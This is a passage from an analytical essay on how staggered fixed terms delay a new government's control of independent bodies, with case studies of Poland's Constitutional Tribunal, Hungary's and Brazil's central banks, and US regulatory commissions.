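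The eighth vacancy came 33 months after the coalition took office. If Pawłowicz had not retired three years early, the coalition would have waited 37 months, until January 2027. Both figures are well below the 49 months that Law and Justice should have waited. Most of the difference is due to a cluster of nine-year terms that began in 2015 and so ended in 2024, when the coalition had been in office for only a year.

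Two of the disputed judges, Lech Morawski and Henryk Cioch, died in 2017. Polish law has no remainder rule, which would have limited their successors to the rest of their terms. Piskorski and Wyrembak therefore each began a new nine-year term, according to the list of judges in Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?* (2026). With a remainder rule, both seats would have fallen vacant in late 2024, and the eighth vacancy would have come in December 2025, 24 months after the change of government. The lack of this rule protected Law and Justice's majority for nine more months. It also spread out five vacancies that would otherwise have come together, which is usually good, although nobody planned it.

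The coalition held that Piskorski and Wyrembak had never been judges, because their predecessors had taken seats that were already full. On that view, both seats had been open since the October judges' terms ended in November 2024, and the Sejm did not have to wait to fill them. But it let Piskorski's nine years run out before replacing him. The Tribunal's new leadership did not remove Wyrembak from its list of judges until November 2026, about two months before his term was due to end. Constitutional lawyers quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Z listy sędziów TK zniknęło jedno nazwisko* (2026) pointed to the inconsistency and disagreed about whether he was still a judge.

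### Why the seats stayed empty

Tusk's coalition filled no vacancies until 13 March 2026, by which time six seats were empty and Law and Justice had chosen all nine remaining judges. Szczerbiak describes the coalition's policy as total non-cooperation. The government refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, arguing that the disputed judges and the flawed appointments of its presidents compromised the whole body. It relied on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, which had found that the Tribunal in this form was not a lawfully established court. Electing new judges would have been hard to reconcile with the government's refusal to recognise the Tribunal.

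The coalition also preferred to rebuild the Tribunal through legislation. Parliament passed two acts to do this in 2024, but Duda referred them to the Tribunal itself instead of signing them. Any new judge would in any case have had to take an oath before Duda and then be assigned cases by Przyłębska or by Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to Law and Justice, who succeeded her in December 2024. A friendlier president elected in 2025 would have removed the obstacle of the oath, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the election.

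The coalition could not have gained a majority on the court before September 2026, when the eighth seat fell vacant, even if it had filled the earlier vacancies at once. But because it delayed, for more than 27 months after the change of government every judge on the court had been chosen by the previous majority, and there was no judge from the other side even to write a dissent. The delay also gave Nawrocki an argument against the new judges when the Sejm finally elected them. Terms for seats already vacant run from the day the judge is elected, so the six judges elected on one day in March 2026 should all leave in March 2035. That is a larger group than the five who left in 2015, and a parliamentary election is due a few months later.

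### The oath again

Nawrocki received the oaths of two of the six judges on 1 April 2026 and refused those of the other four, who took theirs in the Sejm on 9 April. He swore in a seventh judge, Sławomir Patyra, on 28 July. On 4 September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, a close ally of Tusk who had been a minister until recently, to Piskorski's seat. Nawrocki refused his oath too, so Berek took it in the Sejm in October. The coalition had now elected eight judges, three of whom had taken the oath before the President.

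Law and Justice and Nawrocki argue that judges must take the oath before the President, and that those who swear it elsewhere have in effect renounced the office. They add that the Sejm broke the rules by leaving seats empty for so long. This objection would explain how many judges he refused in April, since four of the six seats had fallen vacant before he became President in August 2025. They objected to Berek because of his recent political career and what they called his doubtful professional qualifications. The government's lawyers reply that the President's role in the ceremony is purely formal and that the constitution does not require him to take part.

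The Constitutional Tribunal's judgment in K 34/15 partly supports each side. It held that the President must receive every elected judge's oath without delay, which counts heavily against Nawrocki. But the coalition's remedy is to have judges swear before the Sejm, and the Tribunal rejected that in the same judgment, when Civic Platform's deputies asked for it in 2015. Eleven years later, the statute still did not specify who should receive an oath if the President declined to.

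Święczkowski sided with Nawrocki and did not let the five hear cases. He and the President's representatives said that a dispute between state bodies over their powers was pending and that the judges had to wait for its outcome. In a statement covered by Rzeczpospolita's *Niedopuszczeni sędziowie TK* (2026), the five answered that no such dispute existed and that the Tribunal could not resolve one without its full bench. If they were right about the bench, excluding them also blocked the ruling that might have allowed them to hear cases. The quorum of thirteen had blocked the Tribunal in much the same way in early 2016, with the parties' roles reversed.

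By September 2026 the coalition had formally appointed a majority, but the Tribunal's president, Święczkowski, had reduced it to three judges against seven. He also decided which cases went forward. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, later said that in 2026 he had delivered four judgments as reporting judge, all on applications from the President or the judicial council and none on a citizen's complaint. She put the backlog at 1,171 cases (naTemat, *Porażający bilans TK pod wodzą Święczkowskiego. Korwin-Piotrowska ujawnia, co robił*, 2026). She was defending his replacement, and a backlog of that size did not build up in one year, so the pattern in the four judgments is stronger evidence against him than the backlog is.

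### Eight judges and a quorum of eight

On 30 October 2026 the coalition's judges entered the Tribunal's building under the escort of the State Protection Service. Korwin-Piotrowska, claiming to be the most senior judge, ordered Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, to stop work for a month and took charge. Riot police held back protesters outside. Nawrocki turned back from a flight to Senegal, went to the building in the early hours and called the events a forcible takeover of a constitutional body. Tusk replied that the judges had waited weeks to start work and had come under attack when they tried. Experts regarded the takeover as legally doubtful, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026). On 6 November the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction over Święczkowski's and Sochański's appeals.

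Korwin-Piotrowska then needed a general assembly of the judges, which can pass a budget and lift a judge's immunity. Two thirds of the judges must attend, or ten if all fifteen seats count. Eight came on 3 November. Her supporters left out Święczkowski and Sochański because she had suspended them, and Wyrembak because he held a disputed seat. That left twelve judges, so eight were enough. If any one of the three had been counted, the assembly would have needed nine.

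The same rule also caused problems for the other side. If judges can sit only after the President swears them in, the Tribunal had ten working judges in November, and an assembly needed all ten. The three coalition judges the President had sworn in could block an assembly by staying away. Święczkowski had already tried and failed to pass a budget in June and July, which naTemat attributes to conflicts and boycotts among the judges. The assembly of 3 November adopted a budget for 2027.

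Over the next month Korwin-Piotrowska's side removed its opponents through the Tribunal's own procedures. On 18 November the assembly lifted the immunity of Święczkowski and Sochański so that prosecutors could charge them. The possible charges against Święczkowski include exceeding his authority (The Straits Times, *Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges strip immunity from contested tribunal president*, 2026). He called the takeover a coup and said that none of these judges' decisions were valid. On 17 November the European Court of Human Rights had announced that it would not order an emergency halt to the proceedings against him (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court strips chief justice of immunity to face criminal charges*, 2026). Such a refusal does not settle whether the proceedings are lawful.

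On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three judges suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, mainly for keeping the five judges from hearing cases and for failing to get a budget adopted. The panel also found the order of 30 October lawful, the first ruling on that question (OKO.press, *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy*, 2026). That finding carries less weight than it would from a different panel, because two of the three members, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski (named in TVN24, *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego*, 2026), were among the five judges he had kept out. Law and Justice had much weaker grounds when it complained in 2015 that the Tribunal was judging its own case.

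Święczkowski did not accept the suspension, and the court began December with two rival leaderships. When Korwin-Piotrowska called another assembly for 17 December, Sochański, still signing as vice-president, replied that he had not called a meeting for that day. His statement appears in *Korwin-Piotrowska twierdzi, że zwołała ZO. Mocna riposta!* (2026) on Fronda.pl, a right-wing site that shares his view.

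Meanwhile, Nawrocki's office was trying to negotiate a settlement. By 18 November its talks with several parties had produced a single draft, based on a proposal from the Polish People's Party, a member of Tusk's coalition. The head of the office, Zbigniew Bogucki, put agreement at about 70%, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Bogucki* (2026). The Left and Civic Coalition, the alliance around Tusk's party, had stayed away from the opening round, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Reset w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?* (2026). Civic Coalition had the most to give up in any agreement.

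Civic Coalition and the Left had less reason to compromise now that they had a use for the court. On 1 December, after Nawrocki vetoed two acts that would have liberalised abortion law, the speaker of the Sejm, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, announced he would seek the same changes through two applications to the Tribunal. Tusk was preparing one of his own. A month earlier, their side had still treated the Tribunal's rulings as void. Constitutional lawyers consulted for Rzeczpospolita's *Trybunał Konstytucyjny dodatkową izbą parlamentu. Eksperci o omijaniu prezydenta* (2026) expected the new judges to hear such applications but doubted that they would simply carry out instructions, and called the route slow and uncertain.

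## Two central banks: Hungary after 2010 and Brazil after 2023

Central bank boards are easier to study than constitutional courts. Their members vote on the same question, the interest rate, every few weeks, and many banks publish who voted for what. An outsider can therefore see when a government's appointees became a majority and whether they voted differently from the people they replaced.

Hungary's rate-setters had six-year terms, but four of the seven terms ended in the same month. Brazil's rate-setters have four-year terms, which end in groups spread over each presidency. Hungary's longer terms gave less protection. A new government there had appointed a majority of the rate-setters after about ten months, while a new government in Brazil needed 24 months.

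### Four Hungarian seats in one month

The Monetary Council of the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), Hungary's central bank, sets the country's base rate. In 2010 it had seven members: the governor, two deputy governors and four outside members, so four votes were enough to decide.

The cluster of terms dated from the Socialist-led government of Ferenc Gyurcsány. In 2005 parliament let him add four members to the council, through an amendment that Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi* (2005) calls controversial. The budget committee approved one of the four, Tamás Bánfi, by 15 votes to 13. All four had six-year mandates, so their seats fell vacant together in March 2011, giving Gyurcsány's opponents a majority on the council.

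Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, and his government took office on 29 May. The central bank's governor, András Simor, had a six-year term that ran to March 2013. Orbán said publicly that he would have sacked Simor if he could, but European law prevented it. The statute of the European System of Central Banks guarantees every national governor at least five years in office, allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and lets a dismissed governor appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. These protections do not extend to the other members of a rate-setting board.

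The government tried to make Simor leave early, but he stayed until the last day of his term. A bill in the summer of 2010 proposed to cut his pay by 75%, to two million forints a month. The European Central Bank objected that a government may not change the terms on which central bank executives were appointed, as XpatLoop's *ECB Warns Hungarian Gov't Against Cutting MNB Salaries* (2010) reports. In March 2011 Simor told reporters that a high-ranking official had asked him to consider resigning. When he refused, the official asked whether he knew that there would be "tough battles ahead", according to the Reuters journalists Szakacs and Dunai. Fidesz also put Simor's predecessor, Zsigmond Járai, in charge of the bank's supervisory board, where Járai began criticising managers' pay. In December 2011 the government proposed to merge the bank with the financial regulator under a new president,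 with the governor as a vice-president. The European Central Bank protested, as the financial news agency MNI reported.

The four outside seats were much easier to get. The governor had nominated two of the outside members and the prime minister the other two. XpatLoop's *Fidesz To Change Central Bank Act In Hungary* (2010) describes the planned change, which let Fidesz choose all four. Parliament elected Ferenc Gerhardt and Andrea Bártfai-Mager on 7 March 2011 and János Cinkotai and György Kocziszky on 21 March. Kocziszky took his seat on 5 April, according to Central Banking's *Hungary selects final two external rate-setters*. The government's choices then held the four seats needed to decide votes, ten months and one week after Orbán took office.

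On a seven-seat council with evenly staggered six-year terms, a new government would have waited 31 to 41 months for a majority. Clustered terms alone did not remove that delay. Under the old nomination rule, Orbán could have named two members in 2011, but he would have had to wait for the next two until at least March 2013, when Simor's term ended. The deputies' terms also ended that year. He would therefore have waited 33 months or more for a majority, which is within the range for an even schedule. Changing the rule alone would not have been enough either, because an evenly staggered council would have had only one seat to fill in most years. The government needed both to shorten the wait, and the clustered terms made the rule change worth a dispute with the European Central Bank.

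### What the four new members did

All four new members said they would fight inflation, but financial analysts disagreed in 2011 about whom they would serve. One analyst quoted in *UPDATE 3-Hungary govt seeks to reassure mkts with cbank nominees* (Szakacs and Peto, 2011) concluded that they had no political mission to cut rates. Another, Peter Attard Montalto of the bank Nomura, thought the government had appointed them to bring about a rate cut later in the year. A third said it made little sense for the government to take so much criticism for the right to appoint two extra members and then appoint people who agreed with Simor.

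For more than a year the votes fitted the first view better than the second.

| Meeting | The four outside members | Simor and his two deputies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | Two for 7.00%, two for 6.75% | 7.00% | Raised to 7.00% |
| 24 January 2012 | All four for 7.00% | 7.50% | Held at 7.00% |
| 24 July 2012 | Two for 6.75%, two for 7.00% | 7.00% | Held at 7.00% |
| 28 August 2012 | All four for 6.75% | 7.00% | Cut to 6.75% |
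| 26 February 2013 | All four for 5.25% | 5.50% | Cut to 5.25% |

In December 2011 all seven members voted for higher rates, and two of the new members backed the larger increase that Governor Simor wanted (MNB (2011)). A month later the four new members blocked another increase. Simor and his deputies wanted to raise the rate by half a point because Hungary was still negotiating with the International Monetary Fund and confidence in the country was low, but the four preferred to wait and see (MNB (2012)). Simor had thus lost control of the rate some 20 months into Orbán's government, though the vote is easy to overlook because the rate did not change.

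The four split again in July 2012, when only Cinkotai and Kocziszky wanted a cut, according to Hungary Around the Clock's *Hungarian Monetary Council Wary Of Inflation Risks* (2012). On 28 August Gerhardt and Bártfai-Mager joined them. MNB's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting* (2012) give both sides. Against a cut, inflation was 5.8% with a target of 3%, both inflation figures had exceeded the bank's projection, and 16 of the 19 economists in a Reuters poll expected no change. The dissenters said that a cut contradicted the explanations the council had been publishing since June. In favour of a cut, output had fallen for two quarters running, Hungary's risk premium had dropped sharply, and the European Central Bank had been cutting. The majority held that it was "time to act in the interests of growth".

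After that, the four outvoted Governor Simor every month. Central Banking's *Outgoing Hungarian governor fighting a losing battle on monetary council* reports that he had lost five votes in a row by December, and that the rate had fallen from 7% to 5.75%. He lost four to three again at his last rate meeting (MNB 2013).

Whether this was capture is less clear than the voting pattern suggests, because a council of sincere, growth-minded economists would have produced much the same minutes as an obedient one. The government wanted cheaper credit, and its four appointees delivered it by the narrowest possible margin, outvoting every member it had not chosen. But they waited 16 months to do so, and disagreed with one another for part of that time. Their inflation forecast also turned out better than their critics', and by February 2013 the whole council agreed that the short-term outlook had improved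 significantly. Part of that improvement came from the government, which had pushed down some regulated prices and so made rate cuts easier to justify.

### A protected governor without a protected majority

György Matolcsy, until then Orbán's economy minister, became governor in March 2013. Interest rate policy changed very little when Simor's term ended, which suggests that the term had not been protecting it. The council had cut the rate by a quarter of a point in each of Simor's last seven months, and at Matolcsy's first meeting it cut by another quarter-point, to a record low of 5%. BudaPost's *Matolcsy's first rate cut* (2013) describes this as a continuation of the same cautious policy. By June the rate was 4.25%. The change that mattered for interest rates had come two years earlier, when the outside members joined the council.

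Simor still ran the bank, directed the staff who wrote its forecasts, and spoke for it in public. He could also use the minutes to put his objections on record under his name, where investors could read them. Deputy governor Júlia Király, who had voted with him, resigned within weeks of Matolcsy's arrival in protest at the changes Matolcsy was making, and called her departure a "signal of the severity of the situation" at the bank. Orbán nominated Gerhardt, one of the four, to replace her (Budapest Business Journal's *PM nominates Ferenc Gerhardt as MNB deputy governor*). All seven members voted the same way at the June meeting (bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's rate setters again united in June's rate cut decision*, 2013). Simor's long term had preserved a dissenting minority of three and the independence of the bank's management for 33 months, but his side's majority for only ten.

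When a law protects only the chair of a central bank's board, a government that cannot remove the chair can often fill the other seats with its allies. If the board decides by majority, those allies can outvote the chair, who has one vote and perhaps a casting vote. The European statute protects national governors because they sit on the councils of the European Central Bank, and its drafters had no particular reason to think about the national boards.

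### Long terms for Orbán's own appointees

During its sixteen years in government, Fidesz used its parliamentary majorities to fill other independent offices with its own choices, for terms that would outlast an election defeat. As in Poland, the long terms protected the appointees of whichever party had filled the seats last. The president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, had a nine-year term running to January 2030. The president of the State Audit Office had a twelve-year term and had to be elected by a two-thirds vote. The media authority head's term ran to the end of 2030. *Ma jár le Magyar Péter ultimátuma, Sulyok Tamásék még nem mondtak le* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to Fidesz, lists these and other office-holders. A new prosecutor general had started a nine-year term in 2025, and President Tamás Sulyok, whom parliament had elected in 2024, was due to serve until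 March 2029.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority in the April 2026 election. Magyar called on Orbán's appointees to resign by the end of May, but most refused, citing their terms. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to six to amend the constitution and end President Sulyok's term, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote (Zaikova, *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*, citing Politico). The stated reason was a "serious loss of confidence" (The Straits Times, *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office*, 2026). Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July and left office two days later. His term had more than two and a half years left, but it kept him in office for about two months under the new government.

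The same amendment restored a compulsory retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them, including the court's president, Péter Polt. The age limit applied at once to sitting judges, so it is open to the objection the Venice Commission raised over Armenia's fixed terms, even though it looks like a general rule. The court has fifteen seats, so removing four judges did not by itself end the majority held by judges elected in the Orbán years.

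Prosecutor general Gábor Bálint Nagy told an interviewer in the spring that he would stay. He announced his resignation on 22 July, the day after investigators from his own office seized Fidesz's servers in a corruption inquiry. He said he was leaving to protect the prosecution service from political attacks. He had served about one year of his nine-year term (SITA's *Ďalšia Orbánova opora končí* (2026)). Magyar welcomed the news on Facebook and asked the remaining office-holders who would be next.

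Magyar's defence is that these people were never independent. He argued that Sulyok had failed in his role by not standing in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures, and AP's *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) describes the removals as part of dismantling what Magyar calls Orbán's "mafia". On this view, respecting the terms would let a defeated party go on governing through its appointees until 2030 or later. Orbán replied that if parliament could do this to the president, "tomorrow no one will be safe". Sulyok accepted that parliament had followed a lawful procedure but said that the amendment violated constitutional principles. He signed it because he had no constitutional means of resisting it (Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026)).

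Orbán used a two-thirds majority in much the same way, which weakens his complaint but does not make it wrong. A term of office set in a constitution binds a government only if the government cannot change the constitution. The long terms would have worked roughly as Fidesz intended if Tisza had won 55% of the seats. Because Tisza won two thirds, they delayed it by only a few months, and the next party to win two thirds will have a recent precedent to follow.

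One senior appointee, the central bank governor Mihály Varga, kept his post. Varga, a Fidesz member since 1988 and a long-serving minister, had become governor in March 2025. In May 2026 he was the only senior Orbán appointee whom Magyar had not promised to replace, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Investor.bg (*Унгарският гуверньор сигнализира, че няма да пречи на Мадяр*). After Magyar and Varga met on 1 June, the government said it respected the bank's independence (444, *Magyar Péter Varga Mihállyal tárgyalt a kormány és a jegybank együttműködéséről*, 2026). Varga was still reporting to parliament as governor in mid-October (Németh, *Varga Mihály éles határvonalat húzott a parlamentben, itt a jegybankelnök nyolc pontja*, 2026).

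Magyar may have had several reasons for keeping Varga. The European statute protects Varga as it protected Simor. The economist Péter Róna thinks that Magyar wanted to avoid uncertainty in the markets (László B (2026), in *Róna Péter tudja, miért tartja posztján Varga Mihályt Magyar Péter*). Hungary also hopes to adopt the euro, which gives the government a reason to avoid a fight over the central bank. And Varga had earned some trust. In mfor.hu's *A '90-es rendszerváltás óta nem látott fejleményt hoz itt is*, a columnist who had doubted in 2024 that such a loyal party man could be independent withdrew that doubt, because Varga had resisted the Orbán government's pressure for rate cuts from August 2025 onwards. His resistance is a counterexample to the idea that appointees follow whoever appointed them. The new government did intervene elsewhere in the bank, however. In July its finance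 minister recalled two members of the supervisory board and announced a bill to cut fees (Molnár (2026), in *Két tagot is visszahív az MNB felügyelőbizottságából a pénzügyminiszter*). Both moves resemble milder versions of what Fidesz did around Simor.

### Brazil puts the handover in mid-term

Before 2021, a Brazilian president could dismiss the head of the central bank at will. Complementary Law 179, which President Jair Bolsonaro signed in February 2021, gave the governor and the eight other directors fixed four-year terms, with one reappointment allowed. The nine make up the monetary policy committee (Copom), which sets the benchmark Selic rate. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Removing any of them for poor performance requires proof that it is recurrent and approval by an absolute majority of senators.

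Brazil's central bank law ties the start of each term to a fixed date in the president's four-year term. Two directors begin on 1 March of the first year, two on 1 January of the second, the governor and two directors on 1 January of the third, and two on 1 January of the fourth. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, so the schedule cannot drift the way Poland's did.

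A new president who reappoints none of the predecessor's choices can therefore fill two of the nine seats in the first year, a total of four by the start of the second, and seven by the first day of the third. A majority is five, so under Brazil's grouped schedule the wait for one is always exactly 24 months. If the nine four-year terms were evenly spaced, it would be 21 to 27 months. The governor's seat changes hands on the same day as the majority, so no governor can be left, as Simor was, presiding for most of a term over a board controlled by the other side.

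Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated Bolsonaro and took office on 1 January 2023. Bolsonaro had appointed each of the committee's nine members or confirmed them in office under the new law.

| Period | Lula's appointees among the nine seats | Selic rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | 0 | Held at 13.75% |
| August to December 2023 | 2 | Cut to 11.75% |
| January to May 2024 | 4 | Cut to 10.50% |
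| June and July 2024 | 4 | Held at 10.50% |
| September to December 2024 | 4 | Raised to 12.25% |
| January to June 2025 | 7 | Raised to 15.00% |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 7 | Held at 15.00% |

The law delayed Lula's majority as intended, although he did not fill seats as early as it allowed. He nominated his first two directors only in May 2023, and they joined in July instead of March. He lost some influence in the first half of the year, but the date of his majority did not change.

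Staggering explains only part of the difference between Brazil and Hungary. Fidesz had the majority to rewrite the central bank law whenever it liked. To change Law 179, Lula would have needed an absolute majority in both houses of Congress, where his party held a small minority of seats. A Brazilian president with Orbán's majority could have changed the nomination rules or ended the terms. Under Brazil's schedule, there would have been two vacancies in Orbán's first year instead of four, but he might still have enlarged the council.

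### The votes of August 2023 and May 2024

A president can gain influence over a central bank well before appointing a majority of its board. When Brazil's monetary policy committee began cutting interest rates in August 2023, seven months into Lula's government, he had appointed two of its nine members. The committee agreed to cut but split five to four on the size. The governor, Roberto Campos Neto, whom Bolsonaro had chosen, voted for half a point, as did two other members from Bolsonaro's time and both of Lula's appointees, Gabriel Galípolo and Ailton de Aquino. The other four wanted a quarter of a point. The seven older members had split four to three in favor of the smaller cut, so the votes of Lula's two appointees decided the result.

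The split vote of 8 May 2024 attracted far more attention. The committee had cut by half a point at six meetings in a row and had signalled another such cut in March. Then the outlook worsened, both abroad and for Brazil's public finances. Campos Neto and the four other members appointed before Lula's presidency voted to cut by only a quarter of a point. Lula's four appointees, Galípolo, Aquino, Paulo Picchetti and Rodrigo Teixeira, voted for half. Investors noticed at once that the members had split according to which president appointed them, and that Lula's appointees would hold a majority eight months later. The real weakened the next day.

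The vote split much as the Hungarian council's had in August 2012, with nearly the same numbers. But according to the minutes, Lula's four appointees wanted to keep to the committee's guidance because they thought abandoning it would damage the committee's credibility, whereas the government's appointees in Budapest had broken with what the council had been telling the public. All nine members in Brasília agreed that policy had to stay tight. The label "Bolsonaro five" is also loose, because Bolsonaro had only kept on two of the five. Otávio Damaso had first joined the board under Dilma Rousseff, a president from Lula's own party, and Carolina de Assis Barros under Michel Temer.

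At the next meeting, in June, the committee voted unanimously to stop cutting rates. The day before, Lula had said in a radio interview that Campos Neto had a political side and was working to harm the country. Lula's four appointees still voted with Campos Neto, and they did so again in September, when rates started to rise.

### Lula's majority raises rates

On 1 January 2025 Galípolo became governor of Brazil's central bank, and Lula's appointees held seven of the nine seats on its board. Galípolo had been the second most senior official at Lula's finance ministry until mid-2023. Lula had complained about high interest rates for two years. If appointing a majority of the board were enough to capture the bank, rates should have fallen, or at least stopped rising.

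The new majority raised the Selic, Brazil's policy rate, by a full point in January, another in March, half a point in May and a quarter in June. All four votes were unanimous. The June increase took the rate to 15%, its highest level since 2006 and higher than Campos Neto had ever set it.

The January and March increases are weaker evidence than they look. In December 2024, the committee, still under the old majority, had raised the rate by a point and announced that it expected to do the same at the next two meetings. The real had just fallen to a record low, and going back on that announcement would have made things worse. Lula himself said at the end of January that the previous governor had practically settled the increase and that Galípolo could not change course overnight. The announcement did not cover the meetings from May onward, so Lula's majority alone was responsible for the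 last three quarters of a point and for the decision to leave the rate at 15% for the rest of the year.

A sceptic could reply that the new members raised rates in 2025 to prove themselves, and this is probably part of the explanation. Investors expected them to be soft on inflation, so any sign of softness would have weakened the currency and raised inflation, which Lula would have liked even less than high interest rates. This means that the fear of capture helped prevent it, and that fear may fade once a committee has a reputation. In January 2026, after inflation had returned over the previous year to the tolerance band around the 3% target, the committee said it expected to begin cutting rates in March. Brazil was due to hold a presidential election that October. Both an independent committee and an obliging one might well have made the same announcement, so it is weaker evidence about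 the committee's independence than the increases of 2025.

Bolsonaro's experience points in the same direction. Between March 2021 and August 2022 the committee under Campos Neto, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, raised the Selic from 2% to 13.75%. The last increase came two months before Bolsonaro lost the election. Neither president got the interest rates he wanted from his own appointees. Compared with Hungary, this is fairly good evidence that secure terms can let appointees go against the politicians who appointed them. However, it comes from one country over five years, and in both periods high inflation left the committee few defensible alternatives.

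### Two years with an opponent's central bank

Lula's objection to the law was democratic and does not depend on whether Campos Neto made mistakes. Voters had chosen a president who promised growth, but for the first half of his term, officials picked by the man he had defeated controlled interest rates, and with them much of the government's room to spend. Campos Neto had not helped matters by voting in 2022 in the yellow football shirt that Bolsonaro's supporters had adopted. Lula's Workers' Party had opposed the reform from the start. It and another left-wing party challenged the law in the Supreme Court and lost by eight votes to two in August 2021. The case concerned the narrower question of whether Congress could pass such a law if the president had not proposed it.

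Defenders of the law answered that the delay was its purpose, because a president who can change the committee at once will be tempted to order cheap credit before an election. They added that the law applied equally to every president. Lula had to wait two years for his appointees to form a majority, but they would keep it for the first two years of the next presidential term.

Their better argument is that Brazil's National Monetary Council, not the committee, sets the inflation target. The council has three members: the finance minister, the planning minister and the central bank governor. Lula's ministers therefore had two of the three votes from his first day in office. If they thought the 3% target was too low and was forcing rates up, they could have raised it without Campos Neto's agreement. They debated it for months and, in June 2023, kept it at 3%. After that, it was hard to sustain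 the complaint that an unelected official had imposed his own economic policy. The remaining dispute was over how fast to reach a goal that the elected government had confirmed.

The reply only partly answers the objection. Changing the target in early 2023 would probably have frightened investors and raised long-term interest rates, so the ministers had less freedom than their two votes suggest. The judgement about how quickly to reach the target also matters a great deal to people who lose their jobs in the meantime. But an elected government that sets the goal and waits two years to choose most of the people who pursue it gives up much less control than one that must wait to do both.

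## The United States: regulatory commissions and the Federal Reserve

The Hungarian and Brazilian cases each cover one handover of power. The United States has had regulatory commissions with fixed, staggered terms for more than a century, so researchers can average how long it takes a new president to gain control of a commission over many presidencies.

*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) measures how long presidents took to gain majorities on twelve commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It covers presidents from Warren Harding, who took office in 1921, to George W. Bush, with 90 observations, each for one commission during one president's first term. When the White House had changed parties, the new president's party took 13 to 14 months on average to gain a majority on a commission. Presidents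 took longer to appoint a majority of the members personally, 26 months on average across all presidents.

### Party members and appointees

The first measure counts every commissioner from the president's party, including those earlier presidents appointed. The second counts only the president's own appointees, some of whom belong to the other party because the law often limits how many commissioners can come from one party. At the FTC, for example, the limit is three of five, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

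Suppose a new president inherits a five-seat commission with three members of the opposing party and two of his own. If commissioners vote with their party, he gains control once he replaces one opposition member with someone from his own party, but if they vote with whoever appointed them, he has to wait until he has filled three seats.

Devins and Lewis first suspected that presidents could soon control a commission, because members resigned often and the opposition seats went to people who agreed with the president anyway. In 2001, for example, Bush quickly appointed three people to the Federal Communications Commission, including a Democrat who had worked for a conservative Southern politician. Two years later the commission relaxed its limits on owning newspapers and television stations together.

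The data contradicted both parts of that idea. Presidents waited longer than Devins and Lewis had expected, and commissioners from the other party usually stayed loyal to it. Opposition senators had learned to delay nominations, including those of the president's own party members, until the president also nominated their party's choices. Devins and Lewis date the change to Ronald Reagan's presidency. Before 1980 the two parties overlapped more, and a commissioner's party predicted his votes less well.

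The party majority is therefore probably the better measure of control for recent decades, which makes the delay closer to one year than two. Control is also more complete once the president gains it, because members of his party now rarely break with him on issues that divide the parties.

A president who succeeds someone from his own party usually inherits a party majority, so the wait for one is only one to two months. Presidents failed to reach a party majority in one case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under Jimmy Carter. They failed to appoint a majority of members in about a tenth of cases, mostly because the presidency did not last a full term.

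Under the formula for evenly staggered terms, a new president would wait 24 to 36 months to appoint a majority of a five-seat commission with five-year terms, and 34 to 50 months with seven-year terms like the FTC's. The measured average of 26 months is near the bottom of the first range and well below the second. The comparison is rough because the twelve commissions differ in size and term length, but it suggests that early departures noticeably shortened the wait.

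The wait for a party majority has also grown. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months on average, partly because the Senate had been taking longer to confirm commissioners since the mid-1970s. Reagan had been much faster because a Senate controlled by his own party confirmed his new nominees quickly, and because he made six recess appointments in his first year. These appointments let a president fill a seat temporarily while the Senate is away.

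### Who leaves and who stays

When the White House changed party, the new president found more vacancies on the commissions, but the extra ones were in seats his own party had held. Devins and Lewis found an average of 0.76 empty seats per commission after such a change and 0.39 when the same party stayed in power, or about nine vacancies against four or five across twelve commissions. Filling the extra vacancies only restored the strength the president's party already had. Seats held by the other party, which he needed for a majority, were empty less often than after a handover within one party.

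How long a new president waits to fill an opposition seat depends partly on how his predecessor assigned the terms. A president with several seats to fill usually gives his own partisans the terms with the most time left and members of the other party the terms that end sooner, which breaks no rule and leaves the schedule unchanged. Suppose a commission has five seats and one term ends each year. If the first two terms to end belong to the new president's own party, his first two appointments don't change the party balance, and he waits two to three years for an opposition seat. If an opposition term ends first, he waits less than a year.

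The other reason is that commissioners from the opposition party tend to stay longer. After the presidency changed parties, they left about four and a half months before their terms ended, on average, compared with about 11 months for commissioners from the president's party. They presumably knew that leaving sooner would give the president another seat to fill. Many stayed on as holdovers after their terms expired. In George W. Bush's first term, a quarter of the commissioners who left had served longer than their terms, compared with about 15% in Dwight Eisenhower's.

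Part of the delay that Devins and Lewis measured therefore came from members serving their full legal terms when an opponent was in the White House. They could do so only because the president could not dismiss them for disagreeing with him.

### Terms without protection from dismissal

When Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do. That left two members from each party. Trump needed only the Senate, which his party controlled, to confirm a Republican to replace Khan. He would probably have had a Republican majority well before the historical average of 13 to 14 months.

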